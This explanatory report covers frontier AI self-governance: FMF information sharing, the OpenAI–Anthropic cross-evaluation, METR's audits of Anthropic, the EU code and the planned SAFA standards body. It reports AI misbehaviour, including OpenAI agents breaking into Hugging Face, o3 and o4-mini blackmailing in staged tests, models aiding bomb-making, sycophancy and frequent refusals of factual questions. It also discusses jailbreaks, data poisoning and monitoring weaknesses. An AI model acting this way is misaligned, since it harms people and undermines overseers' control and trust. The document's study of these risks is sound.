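Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. All six signed the information-sharing agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
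- **Threats** are attempts to break into frontier models or manipulate them. Members can share who is responsible and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could do large-scale harm, such as hacking, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, or acting without human direction.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information voluntarily. Recipients may use it only for nine listed purposes, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, a company that learns of a new jailbreak may train its model to resist it, build a test around it or look for customers who have used it.

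The narrow scope also helps with competition law, because prices and release dates fall outside all three categories. Capabilities of concern are more awkward to share, because a company that warns its rivals that its unreleased model can design a pathogen also tells them how advanced its research is.

By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. In May it reported that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

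Outsiders can't check this sharing, because the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) hasn't said how many warnings members exchanged, who sent them or what anyone fixed as a result. A company could join, receive everyone else's warnings and send none. Some secrecy is necessary, since a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the number of warnings and the average time to fix a flaw would be of little use to them.

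In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. California later sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's safety agreement with other firms covers models that act on their own, so the company could have used it to warn the other five members, but the public has no way of knowing whether it did.

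In February the FMF planned to try sharing safety information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this. SpaceX's AI division and the Chinese developers are not members. If safety knowledge does the most good when the least careful developers have it, as in some of the race models, the FMF needs to reach companies that have shown little interest in joining a safety organisation.

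### Sharing, responding and reporting

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes them in its May 2026 brief:

| | Information sharing | Incident response | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | As soon as a company identifies an incident | After an incident, by a deadline |
| Who | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed | The company informs an authority |
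| Why | To learn and prevent harm | To contain the damage and recover | To let the authority oversee the industry |

Suppose a developer called Alder discovers during testing that its model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus if the user asks for the answer as a spreadsheet formula. Nobody has been harmed, and Alder may have no legal duty to tell anyone, but it shares the prompt with the other FMF members as a vulnerability. One of them, Birch, finds that its own model has the same weakness and fixes it.

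Three weeks later, Alder's monitoring software finds a customer who used a variation of the trick before Alder finished its own fix. The security team's incident response is to close the account, save the records, block the variation and call in a biologist to judge how useful the answers were.

If the law where Alder operates counts this as a reportable incident, Alder must also notify the authority by the deadline. Alder may not yet know why its fix failed, so a very short deadline would produce a report full of guesses. The authority also needs staff who can act on the report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that requiring companies to report incidents doesn't give anyone the ability to respond to them. The Forum noted in slides for a NIST workshop that it takes no part in compulsory reporting.

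Mandatory reporting can discourage companies from warning each other. If sending the first warning to Birch had obliged Alder to file an official report, Alder's lawyers might have advised it to say nothing. The FMF therefore wants near misses to stay in voluntary channels. This is a reasonable way to encourage candour, but it also suits the FMF's members, who would have fewer reports to file. It leaves the authority unaware of near misses that could show where the next serious incident will come from.

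### Cooperation against copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to exchange information about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Each company sees only the questions sent to its own models, so by sharing information they can detect copying sooner and identify who is doing it.

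The safety argument against distillation is that a copy acquires the original model's abilities without its safeguards. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the FMF's director told a congressional subcommittee that hostile states could use such copies in cyberattacks, and that criminals could too if the developer published the weights. He argued that no effort to secure American infrastructure would be effective without action against distillation.

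The companies also have money at stake. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit a year, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report republished by Hindustan Times. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* says the companies are cooperating to defend their commercial edge against cheaper Chinese models.

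The cooperation seems to be at least as much about commerce as safety. The companies let outside developers distil their models to build products that don't compete with theirs, even though those distilled models could lack safeguards too. They also haven't shown how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. If Chinese developers could reach the same level without it a few months later, stopping it would only delay powerful models without safeguards, though the delay would give defenders time to prepare.

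The commercial motive makes the legal position harder. People familiar with the effort told Bloomberg that uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting what the companies shared about distillation. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would protect the sharing of information about dangers to everyone, namely loss of control and cyber and biological threats, as well as about Chinese attempts to extract data, which threaten the companies' profits.

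### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's released models. They used the public developer APIs, with some external safety filters relaxed. They exchanged results before publishing them on the same day in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the main test, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful played the user and invented situations from 250 starting prompts. Most conversations lasted 32 turns. Another copy of Claude scored them, usually without being told which model it was judging.

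GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with serious crimes, including bomb-making and planning terrorist attacks, and a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most tests, though it wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In a separate set of staged dilemmas, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

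OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. On factual questions without access to the web, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more questions and got more of them wrong. OpenAI also ran the models 100 times in each of 13 situations that tempted them to deceive, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

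Each company had built its tests around its own models, which distorted some of the results. Anthropic's software presented tools to the OpenAI models in a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI's automated grader misclassified some of Claude's refusals. In one test, a landlord who despised disabled people asked what he could tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and told him to apply them equally to everyone, and the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak. OpenAI's researchers read the answers themselves and concluded that such errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models on that set of tests. Both companies warned against using the results to rank their models.

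OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found in the exercise generally matched its own research priorities, though it valued the unfamiliar scenarios, such as tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic learned about limitations in its models and its tests. Its researchers expected such exercises to remain a small part of their work because they take so much organising. They thought publishing tests for anyone to use would reach more developers, but a developer can train its model to pass a published test.

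Competitors have a motive to look hard for faults in each other's models, which an evaluator who depends on the company for work may lack. They also have a motive to be gentle when each is about to publish findings on the other's models. The results included serious faults in both companies' products, so neither seems to have been very gentle. But the companies chose which tests to run, and all the models were already on sale.

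The companies don't appear to have repeated the exercise. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, according to a Techzine article quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had nearly reached a new agreement. It would have been legally binding, covered only released models and barred each side from keeping the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, says the talks took place earlier that year.

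News outlets disagree about what happened next. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing, but two days later *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had dropped the deal after reaching the contract stage. In November, OpenAI instead gave four independent evaluators deeper access to its internal models and systems than a competitor was likely to get.

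### Project Glasswing

A company can also let others use a model without revealing how it works. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations restricted access to a model with strong hacking skills so that they can find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Glasswing began in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Meserole notes that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, the harder of the two sets of hacking puzzles in the Network's 2025 exercise. OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

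A defender can use such a model to search its code for flaws, then write and test repairs. When the defender releases a repair as an update, everyone who installs it is safer, including people outside Glasswing. This advantage lasts only until an open-weight model catches up, because attackers can then search the same software without needing access from Anthropic.

Meserole thinks the organisations most exposed to AI-assisted attacks are small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, many of which have weak defences and outdated systems. These operators are less likely to have staff who could use a restricted model, and their old equipment may never receive the updates that better-funded defenders produce. Organisations that do have access to a restricted model can also lose it, as Glasswing's partners did with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

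### Why nuclear operators and banks share

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Misled by their instruments, the operators cut off emergency cooling water, but they found the problem in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake and about half the reactor core melted.

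American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team spends around two weeks watching control room and maintenance work, then compares what it saw with INPO's standards. The plant's management receives a confidential report and a rating. At a private annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare.

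US nuclear power companies had good reasons to be candid with each other. An accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*. Most were also regional monopolies with regulated prices, so they could show each other how they maintained their pumps without losing customers.

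A poor rating from INPO could also raise a plant's insurance premium, and the federal regulator could shut a plant down. In 1987 the regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, which had complained about the plant for years, then sent the owner's leadership a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in Moscow in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, extended peer review to other countries. Soviet and American operators both joined while their governments were still rivals. But WANO has no international regulator behind it and relies more on persuasion. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan was a member when three of its reactors melted down in 2011. WANO then made its reviews more frequent and added preparation for severe accidents. Reviewers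 can miss problems even under the stronger American system. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

Banks compete for customers, yet since 1999 they have warned each other about cyberattacks through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). Criminals who attack one bank often try the same method on the next, so a warning is most valuable in the first few hours. Sharing it does the sender little harm, because an attacker's internet address reveals nothing about the bank's products. Members can submit reports anonymously and use colour codes to show how widely recipients may share them. When attackers flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic in 2012, the banks exchanged technical details that helped the next targets prepare.

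The FMF's agreement is more like the banks' arrangement than like INPO. Jailbreaks and distillation attempts come from outside, all the members face similar attackers, and a company can report an attempt without embarrassing itself. The companies can probably share this kind of information well even while competing hard. The banks have had firmer legal protection, however, because the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats fits their warnings better.

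AI companies lack most of the conditions that made nuclear operators open about their own mistakes. They compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn valuable trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared even independent evaluators inside their offices might carry secrets to competitors, and that one proposed safeguard was for company staff to watch them work. OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other avoided this problem by examining only finished products, whereas an INPO team examines how a company is run, including whether employees follow the rules when they are tired or behind schedule.

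A safety problem at one AI company increasingly affects the others. After a report of one jailbreak in Anthropic's model in June 2026, the US government took a much closer interest in OpenAI's next release too. But the American AI industry has no equivalent of INPO, the nuclear power industry's safety body, to inspect every company, and no insurer or licensing authority routinely penalises the careless ones. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch an industry standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They are planning it without government oversight, so it would start without the kind of regulator that made INPO's criticism hard to ignore.

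## Common codes, reporting and audits

Most leading AI companies publish a policy on how they will handle dangerous models, as many of them promised in Seoul in 2024. Each company writes its own policy, judges for itself whether it has complied and can change the policy at any time. Governments and companies have come up with four ways to hold them to a common standard: an EU code, the only one of the four backed by legal penalties; reports that companies file with the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries); a pledge to the White House; and a standards body that three of the companies want to run themselves.

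### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose AI models since August 2025. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose this risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act sets out these duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail.

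Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025. More than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others contributed. AI companies also had their own workshops with the drafters, and campaigners complained that this gave the companies too much influence.

The Code has chapters on documentation, on copyright, and on safety and security. The safety chapter is only for companies whose models pose a systemic risk. They must:

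1. Write a framework that defines levels of risk and explains which levels the company will accept.
2. Assess each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people.
3. Bring in independent evaluators to test the model, in addition to the company's own staff.
4. Release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable under the framework.
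5. Send a report explaining that decision, normally before release, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
6. Report serious incidents to the AI Office, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, and ten for a death.

A company may know little after two days, so the Code allows the first report to cover only what the company knows by then, as long as fuller reports follow.

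A company does not have to use outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, so companies may have good grounds to use the second exception.

A larger weakness is that the Code sets a common procedure but lets each company decide how much risk is too much. Two companies could follow it faithfully and still release models that differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

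The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to fix or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to withdraw a model works much better when the developer controls access than when thousands of people have already downloaded the weights.

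Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories get a recognised way to show that they comply, while other companies have to show it some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

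### Reports to the OECD

In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima Process. It lists 11 actions, such as testing models before release and reporting their limitations. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected reports from companies on what they do about each action.

Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire in their own words. It covers how they identify risks, how they manage those risks and secure their systems, what they tell the public, how they govern themselves and handle incidents, how they label AI-made content, what safety research they fund, and what they do for wider human interests. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't check whether they are true.

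Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, in April 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, several large Japanese companies, and some small organisations that don't build frontier models. In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of the reports. It found that organisations used a wide range of methods to assess risk and that large technology companies tended to have more advanced practices. Few organisations apart from some large ones used watermarks or similar tools to mark AI-made content.

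These findings describe what organisations chose to report about themselves. A company with poor practices could decline to file. Free-text answers are also hard to compare, since "adversarial testing" could mean an afternoon's work or thousands of hours. The reports are probably most useful to smaller companies looking for practices to copy, and to journalists who want to compare a company's description of its safeguards with what happened when those safeguards failed.

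### The White House commitment

At the end of September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceX's AI division). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the staff who oversee this enough authority, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress.

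Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only regulation and strong legal liability would reduce the risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the agreement in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start.

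The commitment had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement reported by CNA, they agreed to do the following:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will put internal controls in place, including ones that stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways |
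| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadlines are for hiring auditors. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A board committee that meets on time may have little to read, because the auditor could have started only a month earlier and the company adopted its standards the same day.

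The commitment may be slightly more than "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving the public, which might include announcing an audit and never holding one. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the task force and attended the December meeting. But Trump left the commission out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

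Each company also chooses its own auditor, and the published terms don't specify what the auditor may see or publish. Financial auditing shows why this matters. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The auditor approved accounts that concealed enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress set up a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies, but nobody inspects AI auditors.

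### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence of what an outside AI audit can find probably comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. AI companies do give it free access to their models.

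In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much about risk. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

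The next review covered the risk that Anthropic's models might act against its wishes in a high-stakes setting. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the company's August report. Their best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do such harm, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

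When a company's models are rapidly getting more capable, this is a much less reassuring reason for low risk than good safeguards would be. A reader of the public report could have agreed with its conclusion without noticing the difference. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing.

In November METR reported on a more sensitive question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its researchers had spent about 11 weeks on the company's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes their description of the evidence, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between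 March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

One of the researchers' main measures, a combined benchmark score, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told them AI was mostly assisting people and had not yet taken over much of the work. They found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more data.

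METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than double. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was defensible but misleading, because most readers would have imagined a speedup well short of double.

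The difference mattered under Anthropic's own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but judged that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones.

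### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check most of the November assessment because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, as METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's cuts to the full version, which ran to about 100 pages, included the analysis of possible bottlenecks and a detailed list of the data METR had used. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show METR at all. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

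Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" to move faster. His argument is fair, and some of the race models support it, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. Nobody outside the company and METR can judge whether every redaction was necessary.

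How much companies disclose in an audit seems to depend a great deal on its subject. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies can probably be more open about how they monitor their agents than about what speeds up their research.

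One remedy would be for someone other than METR to read the uncensored version. The AI Office could probably request much of the underlying material where it bears on systemic risk, and thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it. Either body could then check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to competitors, provided its staff kept them secret.

Anthropic has since given METR better terms. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. This is separate from the November assessment, which began earlier. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware and office space. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings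 about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these publicly but can't reveal what was removed.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also decides which evaluators to invite and how much access to give them. Even if the company never censors an evaluator's work, it could decline to invite back one that embarrasses it.

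### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a shared standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies were also considering whether SAFA should test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it.

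The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation, backed by the US government, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports his view that most of its "substantial" funding would have to come from industry, to pay for expert staff and compute. The companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They went ahead without the government and still hoped to launch by early 2027, The Information reported.

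On that schedule, SAFA will probably arrive too late to certify the auditors that the White House signatories have promised to hire by 31 December. It could still help by specifying what auditors must see, so that a company can't look good by hiring an auditor that asks to see less.

SAFA's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. The two would have little in common beyond being private bodies that write rules for their own industry:

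| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that sell securities to the American public | Three founding companies; no known duty for others to join |
| Powers | Inspects members, fines them, suspends them or expels them | Would set standards and certify auditors; enforcement powers not settled |
| Board | More members from outside the industry than from inside it | Not announced |
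| Government oversight | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules, inspects it and can overturn its penalties | None |

FINRA's power comes mainly from compulsory membership. A stockbroker that FINRA expels generally can't keep selling to the public, whereas an AI company that left SAFA could keep selling its models. SAFA could include fines in its members' contracts, but a company facing a large fine might prefer to leave. Customers or insurers could make leaving expensive by requiring SAFA's approval, though none are known to have promised to do so.

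Government oversight also protects the firms that a self-regulator punishes. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body shouldn't decide on its own whether a company stays in business. SAFA would have no agency above it to hear such an appeal.

Without that oversight, SAFA's founders would also run a greater risk under competition law. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker without giving him a reason. The Court ruled this way partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. If SAFA refused to approve a competitor's model or auditor, a court might also ask who could review that refusal.

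### Who would be shut out

Meta objects in principle to industry-wide safety standards. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products, without a public or private body governing them all. Meta's record is fairly consistent with this. It rejected the EU Code, but took part in METR's pilot and signed the White House commitment, which leaves each company to choose its own auditor and standards.

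The argument for leaving safety to each company works best when a faulty product mainly hurts the company's own customers, who can go elsewhere. It works badly for a model that helps start a pandemic, because most of the victims would never have chosen to use it. Zuckerberg does have a point about who would write the rules, since three of Meta's main competitors would decide what counts as safe enough. They could also learn a good deal about Meta's unreleased models if SAFA tested them.

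Smaller developers have the same worry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. A month of testing that costs a few million dollars would hardly matter to Google but might delay a small company's only product. The EU reduces this problem by applying its safety chapter only to very large training runs. SAFA could do the same by tying its standards to what a model can do, so that a small company would have to meet all of them only if its model were dangerous.

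Open-weight developers of any size would be unable to meet some standards. For example, SAFA might require a company to cut off customers who misuse a model, or to withdraw the model after a serious incident. Anthropic could comply, but a developer can't do either once it has published its weights. All three founders keep the weights of their best models private, so such a rule would affect them little and might remove some of their cheapest competition. It might also be a good safety rule, since nobody can repair or recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

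The American electrical code shows how hard it can be to separate these motives. In 1980 the private association that writes the code voted on whether to allow plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had safety arguments as well as commercial ones. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the companies weren't immune from antitrust law just because governments routinely adopted the association's code. SAFA could make a repeat less likely by giving outsiders a majority on its board, as FINRA does, and by publishing the evidence for any standard that open-weight developers can't meet.

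## International pledges and how far they were kept

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies each promised to publish, by February 2025, a policy for handling dangerous models. International AI pledges rarely include a date or a document that anyone can look for, so this one is the best available test of whether companies keep such promises. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 of them had published a policy by late 2025. In autumn 2026, governments and companies made two broader pledges, neither with a deadline.

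### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain held the first in a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation* reported that they also agreed to set up a scientific network to monitor the field. The summit led to the International AI Safety Report. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that public institutes would test new models before release.

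In late April 2024, three of the four main developers that had agreed to testing by the UK AI Safety Institute still hadn't given it access to their models before release, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. OpenAI and Anthropic later gave it access under separate agreements.

At Seoul, governments promised to work out shared risk thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk, such as helping someone acquire a chemical weapon. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that they aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. China did not sign. The summit's most lasting results were the companies' commitments and the Network of national institutes.

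The thresholds did not appear at the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as published by Canada's Prime Minister's Office, gives priority to wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. Europe 1's *61 pays, sans les États-Unis, s'accorde pour une IA «ouverte»* puts the number of first signatories at 61 countries, including China, while The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) puts it at 58. The United States and Britain declined to sign. US Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government thought the text lacked practical detail and said too little about national security. The summit did create an observatory of AI's energy use, led by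 the International Energy Agency.

By the Delhi summit in February 2026, the emphasis had moved from danger to economic development. French President Emmanuel Macron began his speech with a Mumbai street vendor who couldn't open a bank account ten years earlier and now takes instant digital payments, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China, but it was voluntary and put no limits on frontier models. The United States probably endorsed it more because it required so little than because Washington had changed its mind. Several companies promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

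### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) with 16 signatories. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with companies from Canada, France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and China. Four more companies joined later. The final 20 include three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

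The commitments require each company to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risk below the threshold;
- publish a safety framework explaining all this before the Paris summit.

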